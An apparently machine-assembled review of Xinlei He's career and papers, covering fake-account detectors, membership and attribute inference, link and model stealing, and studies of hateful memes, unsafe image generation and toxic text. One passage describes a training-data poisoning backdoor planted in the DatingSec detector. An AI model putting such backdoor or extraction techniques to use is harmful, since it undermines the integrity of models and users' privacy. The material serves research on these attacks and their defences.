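# Xinlei He: education, doctoral work at CISPA and career at HKUST (Guangzhou)

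## Career outline and training at Fudan University, 2013–2020

Xinlei He is a computer scientist who works on the security, privacy and safety of machine learning. Much of his research concerns what an outsider can extract from a trained model that its owner did not intend to share, such as the records it was trained on or a working copy of the model. He has also worked on hateful and toxic content online and on detecting text written by language models. Since February 2024 he has been an assistant professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), in southern China.

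The dates below come from He's own CV, and the shorter account on He's home page agrees with them.

| Dates | Institution | Position or degree | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 – June 2017 | Fudan University, Shanghai | Bachelor's in computer science | Yang Chen |
| September 2017 – January 2020 | Fudan University, Shanghai | Master's in computer science | Yang Chen |
| February 2020 – September 2023 | CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, Saarbrücken | Doctorate in computer science | Yang Zhang |
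| February 2024 onwards | HKUST (Guangzhou) | Assistant professor | – |

CISPA is a German national research centre for information security. It belongs to the Helmholtz Association, which runs the country's large publicly funded research centres, and it shares a campus with Saarland University.

In computer security, conference papers matter more to a career than journal articles. The four most important conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P, also called Oakland), ACM CCS, USENIX Security and NDSS. Each reviews full papers, rejects most of them and publishes the rest in its proceedings, so an acceptance is roughly equivalent to an article in a leading biology journal. Of the 17 conference papers on He's CV, 12 are from the first three of these conferences and none is from NDSS. All 12 appeared after he left Fudan.

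Three kinds of attack recur in those later papers. *Membership inference* determines whether a given record was in a model's training data, usually by exploiting the fact that models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on than on new ones. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, for example, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. *Attribute inference* recovers a sensitive property of a record from a model's output about it. For example, an attacker might use the output of a model that estimates age from a photograph to guess the person's ethnicity. *Model stealing* means building a working copy of a model by querying it and training on its answers. The attacker saves the cost of developing the model and can rehearse other attacks on the copy in private.

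At Fudan, Xinlei He studied social network users, and the attackers in his research were people with fake accounts.

### Yang Chen's group

He joined Chen's Mobile Systems and Networking group as a research assistant in 2014, while an undergraduate, according to the author biographies in *DatingSec* (2021), by He, Gong and colleagues. Chen had worked at the University of Göttingen from 2009 to 2011, as deputy head of Xiaoming Fu's computer networks group, and then at Duke University until September 2014. Fu later co-authored several of the Fudan papers, and He spent part of 2018 as a visiting student at Göttingen and at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen.

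The group's projects included work on social networks and mobile apps. *Cross-site Prediction on Social Influence for Cold-start Users in Online Social Networks* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used people's Twitter histories to predict which newcomers to the blogging site Medium would become influential. *Trimming Mobile Applications for Bandwidth-Challenged Networks in Developing Regions* (Xie, Gong and colleagues, 2019) stripped unused code and images out of 2,920 popular Android apps, 89.6% of which still worked afterwards. He also joined a team based mainly outside Fudan, whose paper *On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election* (Salamanos, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) analysed 152.5 million tweets and found that only four of 822 state-sponsored troll accounts were truly influential.

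Xinlei He's CV omits six papers from 2018 to 2020 that the bibliography site CSAuthors lists in its entry *Xinlei He*. They include the troll study and a 2018 conference paper on malicious accounts in the Chinese dating app Momo. The Momo paper is relevant to the history of DatingSec, discussed below.

### DeepScan: the order of events

The oldest paper on the CV is DeepScan, published in *IEEE Communications Magazine* in November 2018. Qingyuan Gong, then a doctoral student in the group, was the first of its eight authors, and Xinlei He was the third. DeepScan is a system for detecting malicious accounts on Dianping, a Chinese site with more than 200 million users where people review restaurants and other venues and "check in" when they visit. Some of these accounts post reviews to promote a restaurant, and others fake check-ins to collect rewards or make a venue look busy.

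In March and April 2017 the team crawled 107,616 Dianping profiles. They excluded users with fewer than five check-ins or fewer than five reviews, and 14 Fudan undergraduates judged accounts from the remainder based on their profile pages. At least two students judged each account, and a third broke any tie. This produced 13,858 labelled accounts, 3,930 of them malicious.

Earlier detectors had mostly worked from totals and averages, such as a user's average travel speed. These lose the order in which things happened. DeepScan keeps it, in three steps:

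1. It cuts each user's history into one-day slices and describes every slice with eight numbers. Four are about check-ins: how many there were, how many followed another within three minutes, how many cities they covered and how far the user travelled. The other four are about reviews: how many, the length of the longest, the most for any single venue, and the number of cities reviewed.
2. It feeds the slices to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. DeepScan uses two, one running forwards through the history and one backwards. Together they yield a probability that the account is malicious and a probability that it is legitimate.
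3. It passes those two probabilities to XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, along with more conventional features such as follower counts, review lengths and the age of the account. XGBoost makes the final decision.

The team tuned the system on half of the labelled accounts and tested it on the other half. Its precision (the share of flagged accounts that really were malicious) was 0.950, and its recall (the share of malicious accounts that it flagged) was 0.978. The usual way to combine the two is the F1-score, their harmonic mean:

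$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

DeepScan scored 0.964 on this measure. The LSTM alone reached 0.961, and the full system fell to 0.864 without the LSTM's two probabilities. An existing detector for the same site scored 0.918 on this data and rose to 0.961 when the team gave it the LSTM's output. These results support using the sequence of events and suggest that the conventional features add very little to it.

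The labels are a weaker point because students decided which accounts were malicious by looking at profile pages, and DeepScan then used data from those same pages. The score therefore measures how well the system reproduces the students' judgement. An account that fooled the students counted as legitimate in both training and testing.

### DatingSec: posts and comments

DatingSec, with He as first author, had better labels. Its data came from Momo, where users can message strangers without first becoming friends. Momo numbered its posts consecutively, so the team counted down from the newest and collected everything published between 14 July and 15 September 2016: 240 million posts, 320 million comments and the profiles of 33 million users. Each profile included a field called "deny code", and Momo confirmed to the team that a value of 1 marked a malicious user.

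Before building their detector, He and colleagues read through the activity of 100 randomly chosen malicious users. About 74 of them misbehaved through what they wrote: 33 sold sex, 20 spammed, 13 were sockpuppets posting deceptive opinions, and 8 ran financial frauds. Most of the spammers, sockpuppets and fraudsters could be identified from their posts. The accounts selling sex were harder to spot because they kept their posts vague and wrote more plainly in comments on other people's posts. A detector that covered only posts would miss many of them, and this observation shaped the design.

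The static half of the system uses an ordinary feed-forward network to process 20 profile features, such as age, nickname length and whether the user pays for premium service, along with three numbers describing the user's position in the network of who comments on whom. The dynamic half follows the user day by day, using 19 numbers that describe each day's activity, plus the topics of the posts and of the comments. The team set the number of topics at 100 and extracted them with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those groups.

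Activity, posts and comments each go through their own two-way LSTM. For each day $t$ the system joins the three results into one vector $m_t$, and stacks the vectors for all the days into a matrix $M$. An attention module then weighs the days against one another. It multiplies $M$ by three learned matrices to get $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and computes

$$\text{Att}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

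where $d$ is the length of each vector. The softmax turns the similarities between days into weights that sum to one, so a few suspicious days can count for more than weeks of normal behaviour. A last layer combines both halves into a probability that the user is malicious.

On 10,000 malicious and 10,000 legitimate users, DatingSec reached an F1-score of 0.857 and an AUC of 0.940. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious user above a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The best of the five other methods scored 0.765 and 0.828. Three of the five used the network of connections between users and did worse still, with AUCs between 0.617 and 0.705, which fits the team's view that ties on a dating app are too loose to be very informative.

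He and colleagues also trained the system on parts of its input:

| Features | F1-score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Posts only | 0.721 | 0.786 |
| Comments only | 0.716 | 0.847 |
| Daily activity only | 0.757 | 0.852 |
| Static features only | 0.775 | 0.852 |
| Posts and comments | 0.824 | 0.904 |
| All dynamic features | 0.847 | 0.924 |
| Everything | 0.857 | 0.940 |

Posts and comments are the two weakest inputs by F1-score when used alone, but together they outperform static features and daily activity combined (0.812). This is good evidence for the paper's main claim. The evidence for the attention module is weaker, because the F1-score was still 0.848 without it.

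In a test with equal numbers of malicious and legitimate users, DatingSec caught 81% of the malicious users and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the legitimate ones. Malicious users are much rarer on Momo itself. Among users with at least five posts, the team counted 254,042 malicious accounts and 7,790,532 legitimate ones, or about one in 32. At the test's rates, DatingSec would flag roughly 207,000 malicious accounts and 664,000 legitimate ones, so about three flags in four would be wrong. The AUC held up in tests with as many as ten legitimate users for each malicious one, but AUC doesn't depend on how common malicious users are, so it doesn't reflect this problem. An operator could require a higher probability before flagging anyone, but would then miss more offenders. Xinlei He and colleagues suggest running DatingSec alongside other detectors to reduce false alarms, which seems right.

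### A first attack on a model, and the link to CISPA

One short experiment in DatingSec looks much more like He's later work. The team simulated an attacker who can tamper with the training data. They gave some malicious users a signature and a nickname that were each 100 characters long, and labelled those users as legitimate. The attacker's aim is for the model to learn to classify anyone with that combination as legitimate. Security researchers call this a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

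With no poisoned data, DatingSec correctly classified 88.5% of the users carrying the trigger. The figure fell to 61.9% with 5% poisoned data, 32.6% with 6%, and 1.6% with 10%. Detection of other users hardly changed, which would make the attack hard to notice. He and colleagues write that the system "still performs well" at 5%, which is generous, since it was already missing more than a third of the users carrying the trigger.

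DatingSec lists Yang Zhang, He's future doctoral adviser, as the fourth of its six authors, with a CISPA address. The journal, *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, received the manuscript on 12 October 2019, nearly four months before He started at CISPA, so the two were probably working together while He was still in Shanghai. This isn't certain, because the journal printed only the final list of authors, and Zhang could have joined between submission and the team's revision in November 2020, nine months into He's doctorate. The 2018 conference paper shows that work on Momo began before He joined CISPA. But the write-up of the backdoor experiment must date at least partly from the revision, since it compares the results with a paper from 2020.

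The journal accepted DatingSec in January 2021. According to He's home page, USENIX Security had already accepted one of his papers, on stealing information from a model.

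## The doctorate at CISPA, 2020–2023: how new kinds of model leak their training data

That paper, on graph neural networks, became one of three in Xinlei He's 2023 dissertation, *Privacy Risk Assessment of Emerging Machine Learning Paradigms*. Most earlier research on privacy attacks studied supervised models, which learn from examples that people have labelled. The dissertation covers three newer approaches: graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them; contrastive learning, which needs no labels until its last step; and semi-supervised learning, which needs only a few.

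Xinlei He defended his thesis at Saarland University on 16 August 2023. Krishna Gummadi chaired the committee, and Yang Zhang, Neil Zhenqiang Gong and Isabel Valera reviewed the thesis. Zhang was also He's adviser, the only one listed in the thesis or on his CV. Zhang had co-authored all three papers and Gong two of them, so Valera was the only reviewer who had co-authored none of them. Michael Backes of CISPA co-authored the link-stealing paper and eight of the 11 other published papers listed in the thesis, but he was neither an adviser nor an examiner.

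The thesis includes a statement of who did what:

| Paper | Venue | Idea | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link stealing | USENIX Security 2021 | Zhang | Xinlei He (attacks) |
| Contrastive learning | ACM CCS 2021 | Xinlei He and Zhang | Xinlei He and Zhang (defence) |
| Semi-Leak | ECCV 2022, a computer vision conference | Xinlei He and Zhang | Xinlei He (attack) |

Xinlei He writes in his thesis that he built and tested everything in all three papers, and that all the authors took part in the writing. Zhang reviewed the thesis and could have corrected this account.

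During the doctorate, he was also a teaching assistant for ten courses, seven on privacy or attacks on models and three on disinformation. In 2022 he won the Norton Labs Graduate Fellowship, worth $20,000.

### Stealing links from graph neural networks

Suppose a social network uses another company's software to build a detector for fake accounts, and sends the company some of the detector's results for debugging. He, Jia and colleagues (2020) showed in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* that these results can reveal who is friends with whom, which the company shouldn't know.

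Their attacker has "black-box" access, which means seeing a model's outputs but not its inner workings. For each node (a user, say), the output is a list of probabilities, one for each class the node might belong to. The main model in the experiments was a graph convolutional network, each layer of which computes

$$H^{(k+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{Q}^{-\frac{1}{2}}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{Q}^{-\frac{1}{2}}H^{(k)}W^{(k)}\right)$$

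Here $H^{(k)}$ contains the features of all the nodes at layer $k$. $\tilde{A}$ is the table of links, with each node also linked to itself, and $\tilde{Q}$ gives the number of links each node has. $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Each layer blends a node's features with those of its neighbours, so two linked nodes end up with much of the same information and their outputs tend to be similar.

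For example, take three nodes with outputs $a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, $b = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $c = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$. One measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two outputs:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{0.66} \times \sqrt{0.54}} \approx 0.99$$

The same calculation for $a$ and $c$ gives about 0.26. The attacker guesses that the first pair is linked and the second is not.

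The attacker can infer a false link when two research papers on the same topic get similar outputs but neither cites the other. The attacker will also miss links between nodes with different outputs. *LinkThief* (Yuxing Zhang, 2024) addressed those missed links by combining similarity with information about the graph's structure around each pair of nodes.

He and colleagues tested the idea on three citation networks and five chemical datasets, using every linked pair and an equal number of unlinked ones. Given no other knowledge, the attack had an AUC of 0.959 on the citation network Citeseer but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical dataset. The team also tried sorting the pairs automatically into a "linked" and an "unlinked" group. On Citeseer, this put 99% of the linked pairs in the "linked" group, and 79% of the pairs in that group were in fact linked. On ENZYMES, it put practically every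 pair in the "linked" group, and only 50% of those were linked, which is no better than guessing.

An attacker may know more than the outputs. The team considered three kinds of extra knowledge: the attributes of the nodes, part of the graph, and a "shadow" dataset, which is a different graph on which the attacker can practise. Having or lacking each of these gives eight possible attacks. These are the AUCs for five of them, using the best shadow dataset in each case:

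| Attacker's extra knowledge | Citeseer | AIDS (chemical) | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.691 | 0.635 |
| Shadow dataset | 0.965 | 0.730 | 0.747 |
| Part of the graph | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.882 |
| Part of the graph and attributes | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.925 | 0.698 |

Part of the real graph helps most, because the attacker can train a classifier on known links. Knowing all three is worse than knowing two because the shadow graph usually has a different number of classes, so the attacker has to drop the features that depend on that number. An attacker with all three would do better to ignore the shadow dataset. The shadow results also slightly overstate the attack, since a real attacker wouldn't know which dataset was best. On ENZYMES, the score was 0.747 with one shadow dataset and 0.514 with another.

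The larger problem, as with DatingSec, is that the attack was tested on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, while real graphs have far more unlinked ones. Given part of the Citeseer graph, the attack had a precision of 0.895 and a recall of 0.946, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 11% of unlinked pairs. In a network of 1,000 people with four friends each, there are 2,000 friendships and 497,500 pairs who aren't friends. At the same rates, an attacker who tested every pair would find about 1,900 friendships and about 55,000 false ones. The attack is more of a threat to someone whose link to a particular person is already suspected. None of the eight datasets was a social network, so the experiments don't directly test the case that makes the attack worrying.

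The team tested only one defence, which was to reveal just the two largest probabilities for each node. Against an attacker who had part of the graph, this lowered the AUC from 0.961 to 0.855 on AIDS but only from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer. He and colleagues concluded that the defence wasn't enough. They suggested adding noise to hide individual links, but left this for future work.

Their attacks targeted models that classify nodes in the training graph. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) extended the idea with ten attacks on models that can also handle new nodes. It again found that outputs leak links even to an attacker who knows nothing about the graph's structure.

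### Contrastive learning: less of one leak, more of another

He and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, turned from links to images. They studied SimCLR, a method that makes two altered versions of each image by cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it. An encoder, the main part of the model, turns each version into a list of numbers called a representation. A small extra network turns that into a vector $z$, and training minimises

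$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}}$$

where $i$ and $j$ are versions of the same image, the sum runs over all the other versions in the batch, "sim" is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when the two versions are close together and far from everything else. Afterwards the developer freezes the encoder and trains a single layer on top of it, with labels, to do a particular task.

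For membership inference, He and Zhang assumed an attacker with black-box access to the target model and a set of images similar to its training data. The attacker trains a "shadow model" on half of those images and compares its outputs on that half with its outputs on the rest. The attacker then looks for the same differences in the target model's outputs to infer which images it was trained on.

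This worked much less well on contrastive models than on supervised ones. On CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one attack had an accuracy of 0.931 against a supervised model and 0.625 against a contrastive one, where guessing would score 0.5. He and Zhang attribute the difference to overfitting, which they measured as accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. This gap was 0.678 for the supervised model and 0.249 for the contrastive one. A contrastive encoder trains on altered images, and only the last layer trains on the originals, so the model has less opportunity to memorise the originals.

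But the comparison isn't quite fair, because He and Zhang first trained every contrastive encoder on 100,000 extra unlabelled images, while they trained the supervised models from scratch. Some of the protection may have come from the extra data.

Attribute inference gave the opposite result. In this attack, the attacker sees an image's representation but not the image, as can happen when a model runs partly on a user's phone and partly on a server. The attacker trains a classifier on other representations whose sensitive attribute is known. He and Zhang tested this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with models that predicted gender and an attacker who wanted to know race. The attack was 42.2% accurate against the supervised model, almost the same as always guessing the most common race (42.1%), and 70.1% accurate against the contrastive one. A model trained only to predict gender can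 discard most other information about a face, whereas a contrastive encoder has to keep whatever distinguishes one image from another, including race.

Their defence, Talos, adds a second classifier that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation. The encoder trains to do its normal job while making that classifier fail:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Talos}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Contrastive}} - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{C}$$

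$\mathcal{L}_{C}$ is the second classifier's loss, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training alternates between this classifier and the encoder, switching after each pass through the data.

Talos cut the attack's accuracy on UTKFace from 70.1% to 60.2%, with little loss of accuracy on gender. He and Zhang call this successful, which seems generous, since Talos removed only about a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing. Talos did better than two of the three existing defences they adapted for comparison. The third, Olympus, reduced attribute inference further but made membership inference easier. On one set of scene photographs, membership inference was 63.1% accurate against Olympus and 51.3% against Talos. Olympus also made the model worse at its own task in several cases.

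Talos also has the practical drawback that the developer must choose in advance which attribute to protect and have it labelled throughout the training data, although a main reason to use contrastive learning is to avoid needing labels.

### Semi-Leak: a leak without overfitting

He and Zhang had also tried querying contrastive models with altered versions of an image instead of the original, thinking the models might remember those, but this didn't produce a stronger attack. The idea worked a year later on semi-supervised models. *Semi-Leak* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first membership inference attack on these models that used altered images.

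FixMatch, one of the methods they attacked, makes two versions of each unlabelled image, one weakly altered by cropping and flipping and the other strongly altered. If the model assigns a probability of at least 95% to one class for the weak version, that class becomes the label for training on the strong version. This trains the model to give the same answer for different versions of a training image, and it should be less consistent on images it wasn't trained on.

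The attack measures this consistency:

1. Make ten weak and ten strong versions of the image and query the model with each.
2. Measure how far apart the outputs are within the weak set, within the strong set, and between the two. This gives three tables of 100 distances.
3. Sort the distances in each table and give all 300 to a small neural network, trained on a shadow model, which decides whether the image was in the training data.

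The attack had an AUC of 0.780 against FixMatch trained on the ten-class image set CIFAR10 with 500 labelled images. The best existing attack scored 0.722. Using 100 versions of each kind raised the new attack's AUC to 0.806. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's exact design. On CIFAR100, using shadow models of other designs lowered the AUC from 0.880 to between 0.835 and 0.875.

The attack grew stronger throughout training because the models became more confident in their predictions on training images, whether or not those predictions were right. This happened with almost no overfitting by the usual measure, since the models were about as accurate on new images as on their training images. An older attack relies on the model's confidence in the correct answer. On CIFAR100 with a related method, FlexMatch, that attack's AUC was 0.955 for labelled training images but 0.370 for unlabelled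 ones, which is worse than guessing, because the model was trained without the true labels of the unlabelled images and often made wrong predictions about them with high confidence.

A developer who checks only for a gap in accuracy would therefore miss this leak. Some of the models were poor, though. With 500 labels, the FixMatch model for CIFAR100 was only 27.6% accurate, and the attack on it had an AUC of 0.874. The CIFAR10 model was 86.6% accurate, closer to what people might use, and it leaked less.

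He and colleagues compared four defences on a CIFAR100 model with 4,000 labels:

| Defence | Model's accuracy | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.918 |
| Stop training early | 0.490 | 0.695 |
| Reveal only the top probability | 0.530 | 0.906 |
| Average four models | 0.549 | 0.905 |
| DP-SGD | 0.034 | 0.598 |

Early stopping was the best compromise. DP-SGD limits each example's influence and adds noise during training, which can provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy called differential privacy. The result in the table is weak evidence about DP-SGD, because the team set the noise to only 0.00001 times the limit on each example's influence. That is far too little for a meaningful guarantee, and the noise probably did not cause the collapse in accuracy.

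### How reliable is membership inference?

Both image papers measured membership inference by accuracy or AUC. These are averages, and a high average doesn't mean an attacker can be confident about any one person. Researchers now usually ask how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most one non-member in 1,000.

Even that may be too lenient if members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, used a version of precision that takes this into account:

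$$\text{Precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

TPR is the share of members that the attack flags, FPR is the share of non-members that it flags, and $p$ is the share of candidates who are members. One early attack on CIFAR100 flagged 99% of members and about 3% of non-members. Its precision is 97% if half the candidates are members, but 78% if only a tenth are.

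Jebreel and colleagues examined 13 well-known membership inference attacks on ordinary classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 combinations reached 95% precision when one in ten candidate records was in the training data. They also required that the target model not be badly overfitted, that it be nearly as accurate as the best models, and that the attack need only a reasonable amount of computation. No attack met all four conditions. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice, and that defences which make models less accurate are often not worth the lost accuracy.

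Their standard is demanding, because an employer or insurer might act on a suspicion well short of 95%, but it is still a useful test of Semi-Leak. The attack does well on overfitting, where attacks usually fall short, since its target models had almost none. It also needs fairly few resources, with one shadow model and 20 queries per image. But its targets were much less accurate than the best models for their datasets, and an AUC of 0.780 doesn't measure how many images an attacker could identify with near certainty.

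Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) retested LiRA, which many researchers regard as the strongest attack, in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. LiRA trains up to 256 shadow models, some with the record in question and some without. It then fits a bell curve to each group's confidence scores and calculates which curve better fits the target's score. The researchers found that standard techniques against overfitting weakened LiRA considerably. Starting from a model already trained on other data weakened it further and made the target more accurate. This strengthens the suspicion that the extra images accounted for part of the privacy advantage He and Zhang found in contrastive models.

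The same study supports the main finding of Semi-Leak. LiRA's success correlated closely with the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. Loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, so this ratio can be large even when the gap in accuracy between new and training data is small.

LiRA was also unstable. When the four researchers repeated the training with different random choices, the records it flagged at the strictest settings changed a great deal, although its ranking of records by risk was steadier. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identified another problem with the strict settings. Researchers usually pool many people's scores before setting the threshold, so a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 for the whole group can be higher for some individuals and lower for others.

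## Joint papers at CISPA, 2021–2024: from privacy attacks to harmful content

The three thesis papers are a small part of what Xinlei He published from CISPA. Xinlei He's CV of April 2024 lists 17 conference papers, including four each at IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and USENIX Security. Of the other five, two appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, two at the computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV, and one at ICWSM, a conference on social media research. Xinlei He was first or joint first author of five of the 17 papers, second author of seven, and a later author of the other five.

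Yang Zhang co-wrote all 17 papers. Michael Backes, CISPA's founding director, co-wrote ten, and Yun Shen, who worked at the Norton Research Group and later at NetApp, co-wrote five. Xinlei He's graduate fellowship also came from Norton. Tianshuo Cong led two papers with Xinlei He as second author.

Savvas Zannettou of Delft University of Technology co-wrote the four papers that deal with hateful, toxic or unsafe content, and none of the others. Zannettou probably helped bring the subject to the group, but Xinlei He had already worked on Twitter trolls while at Fudan, and he helped teach a seminar on disinformation every summer from 2020 to 2022.

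### Copying a model, and proving that someone copied it

Before the shift to harmful content, much of the joint work was about attacks on models. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2021) studied the theft of graph models that can handle nodes absent from their training data. Yun Shen and Xinlei He were joint first authors, and the paper appeared at IEEE S&P 2022.

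The attacker queries the target with a graph of their own, such as a sample of social network users. The answers can take three forms: a probability for each class, an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a node in the model), or a pair of coordinates for plotting the node on a chart. The attacker may or may not know the links between these nodes, which makes six scenarios. If the links are missing, the attack estimates them first.

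Shen and colleagues measured how often the copy was right and how often it gave the same answer as the original, including the same mistakes. Agreement matters when an attacker wants to use the copy to rehearse other attacks on the original. Against one model trained on Pubmed, a network of medical papers, a copy made from embeddings was 87.7% accurate and agreed with the original on 90.6% of nodes. A copy made from plotting coordinates was 82.3% accurate and agreed on 84.6%. So a company that gives customers only a chart of their data may still be letting them copy most of its model's behavior.

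The attacker in these tests had an advantage because the nodes they sent came from the same dataset as the target's training data. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) later used contrastive learning to make more faithful copies with fewer queries, in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*.

*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, ACM CCS 2022) introduced the first watermark for contrastive encoders. A watermark is a secret pattern that the owner hides in a model to recognise stolen copies. Existing watermarks suited models with one fixed task, but the owner of a contrastive encoder doesn't know what tasks customers will use it for. With SSLGuard, the owner trains the encoder to give images with a secret trigger a distinctive representation, which a private decoder converts into a vector known only to the owner. The training includes a simulated theft to make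 the watermark more likely to survive copying.

### Tracing how a hateful meme changes

The first of the four papers with Zannettou, which ICWSM accepted in March 2022, was about anti-Chinese sentiment online. Xinyue Shen was its first author and Xinlei He its second. The next, *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, appeared at IEEE S&P 2023. It examined how people make new hateful memes out of old ones, which is one reason filters have trouble keeping up. Yiting Qu, a doctoral student at CISPA, led the work, and Xinlei He was second of six authors.

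The main example was the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature of a Jewish man. The team looked for variants of it among 12.5 million image-text pairs from 4chan, a message board popular in far-right circles.

Their tool was CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learns by contrastive learning from images and their captions. It turns both into lists of numbers and places an image close to text that describes it. Qu and colleagues found that these lists can be combined in a meaningful way, roughly as

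$$v_{\text{variant}} \approx v_{\text{meme}} + v_{\text{addition}}$$

where each $v$ is CLIP's list of numbers, and the addition can be either another image or a piece of text. Adding the numbers for a country's name to those for the caricature, for instance, should lead to versions of the caricature that represent that country.

The search found about 3,300 variants, some of them linked to particular countries, people or organisations. The method finds images that resemble a combination of two others, but this resemblance doesn't prove that anyone made them that way. Qu and colleagues propose using it to flag new variants for human moderators to check, which doesn't require the method to be right about how an image was made.

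In *Evolver*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to newer models that accept both images and text. They prompted the models to work through how a meme had evolved before judging whether it was hateful, which improved their performance on three public datasets.

### How often image generators drew unsafe pictures

By 2023 anyone could make such images by typing a description. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen et al., ACM CCS 2023) measured how often four image generators produced unsafe pictures. Xinlei He was the third of its six authors.

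Because there was no agreed definition of an unsafe image, the team generated thousands of images with Stable Diffusion, grouped them by meaning and used the five most prominent groups as categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. The political category is debatable, since many political images are harmless.

*On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (Qu, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E mini on three sets of harmful prompts, drawn from 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica, and one set of ordinary captions. The prompts produced about 17,000 images, which a purpose-built classifier sorted into safe and unsafe. The paper calls all four generators open-source, but OpenAI never released DALL·E 2 itself, so the team presumably tested an open reimplementation.

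Overall, 14.56% of the images were unsafe. Stable Diffusion had the highest rate, at 18.92%, and DALL·E 2 the lowest, at 7.16%. These averages depend heavily on the mix of prompts, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. Qu also reports rates from 15.83% to 50.56% across the four models for harmful prompts. This range probably covers only the most effective set of harmful prompts. If it covered all of them, harmful prompts would have to make up less than 40% of the total for the model with the 50.56% rate to stay below 19% overall, which is unlikely because three of the four sets were harmful.

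Of the images generated from ordinary captions, 0.5% were classified as unsafe. Qu considers this worrying because so many people use the generators. But a classifier that wrongly flagged one safe image in 200 would give the same figure even if every image were safe.

The team also tested whether someone could mass-produce hateful memes aimed at chosen targets by combining Stable Diffusion with three editing methods. DreamBooth retrains the generator on a few pictures of a subject so that it can draw that subject in new settings. Textual Inversion leaves the generator unchanged and learns a new "word" for the subject. SDEdit adds noise to an existing picture and has the generator redraw it. With DreamBooth, 24% of the images showed recognisable features of both the original meme and the target. Even at that rate, a harasser could generate many images and keep the good ones.

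Stable Diffusion already had a filter that compared each image with a list of unsafe concepts and replaced close matches with a black square. Koltermann (2023) reports in *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images* that Qu's filter caught many more unsafe images. Qu also recommended removing unsafe images from training data and blocking unsafe words in prompts.

HKUST(GZ) (2024) lists the meme paper and *Unsafe Diffusion* on its website, each as a research project with Xinlei He as the only member. This overstates his role, since Qu led both papers at CISPA. She later wrote her doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Risks in Real-World and AI-Generated Visual Content* (2024), on the same subject, and continued without him in *UnsafeBench* (2024), which tested image safety classifiers on 11 categories of unsafe content.

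### Using language models against toxic text

Xinlei He led the group's work on toxic text and was first of four authors on *You Only Prompt Once*, which appeared at IEEE S&P 2024. In it, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) used language models to decide whether a text is toxic, find the toxic words, and rewrite the text politely.

The usual approach was to fine-tune a model, which means adjusting its internal weights for the task. The team used prompt tuning instead. This leaves the model's weights $\theta$ unchanged and learns only a short prefix $\phi$, a set of "virtual words" that have no equivalent in any language. Training looks for the prefix that makes the correct answer $y$ to each input $x$ most likely:

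$$\max_{\phi} \log P(y \mid x; \theta; \phi)$$

One copy of the model can then serve many tasks, each with its own prefix. The models were versions of GPT-2 and T5, already small and dated in 2023.

For the first task the team used five datasets, balanced between toxic and non-toxic texts. They compared prompt tuning with three existing classifiers, of which Google's Perspective API was the best. The table below gives the F1-scores for Perspective and for T5-base, the model with the highest average. The last column gives T5-base's best score with a prefix trained on one of the other datasets.

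| Test dataset | Perspective | T5-base, prefix from same dataset | T5-base, best prefix from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.703 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| USElectionHate20 | 0.506 | 0.833 | 0.581 |
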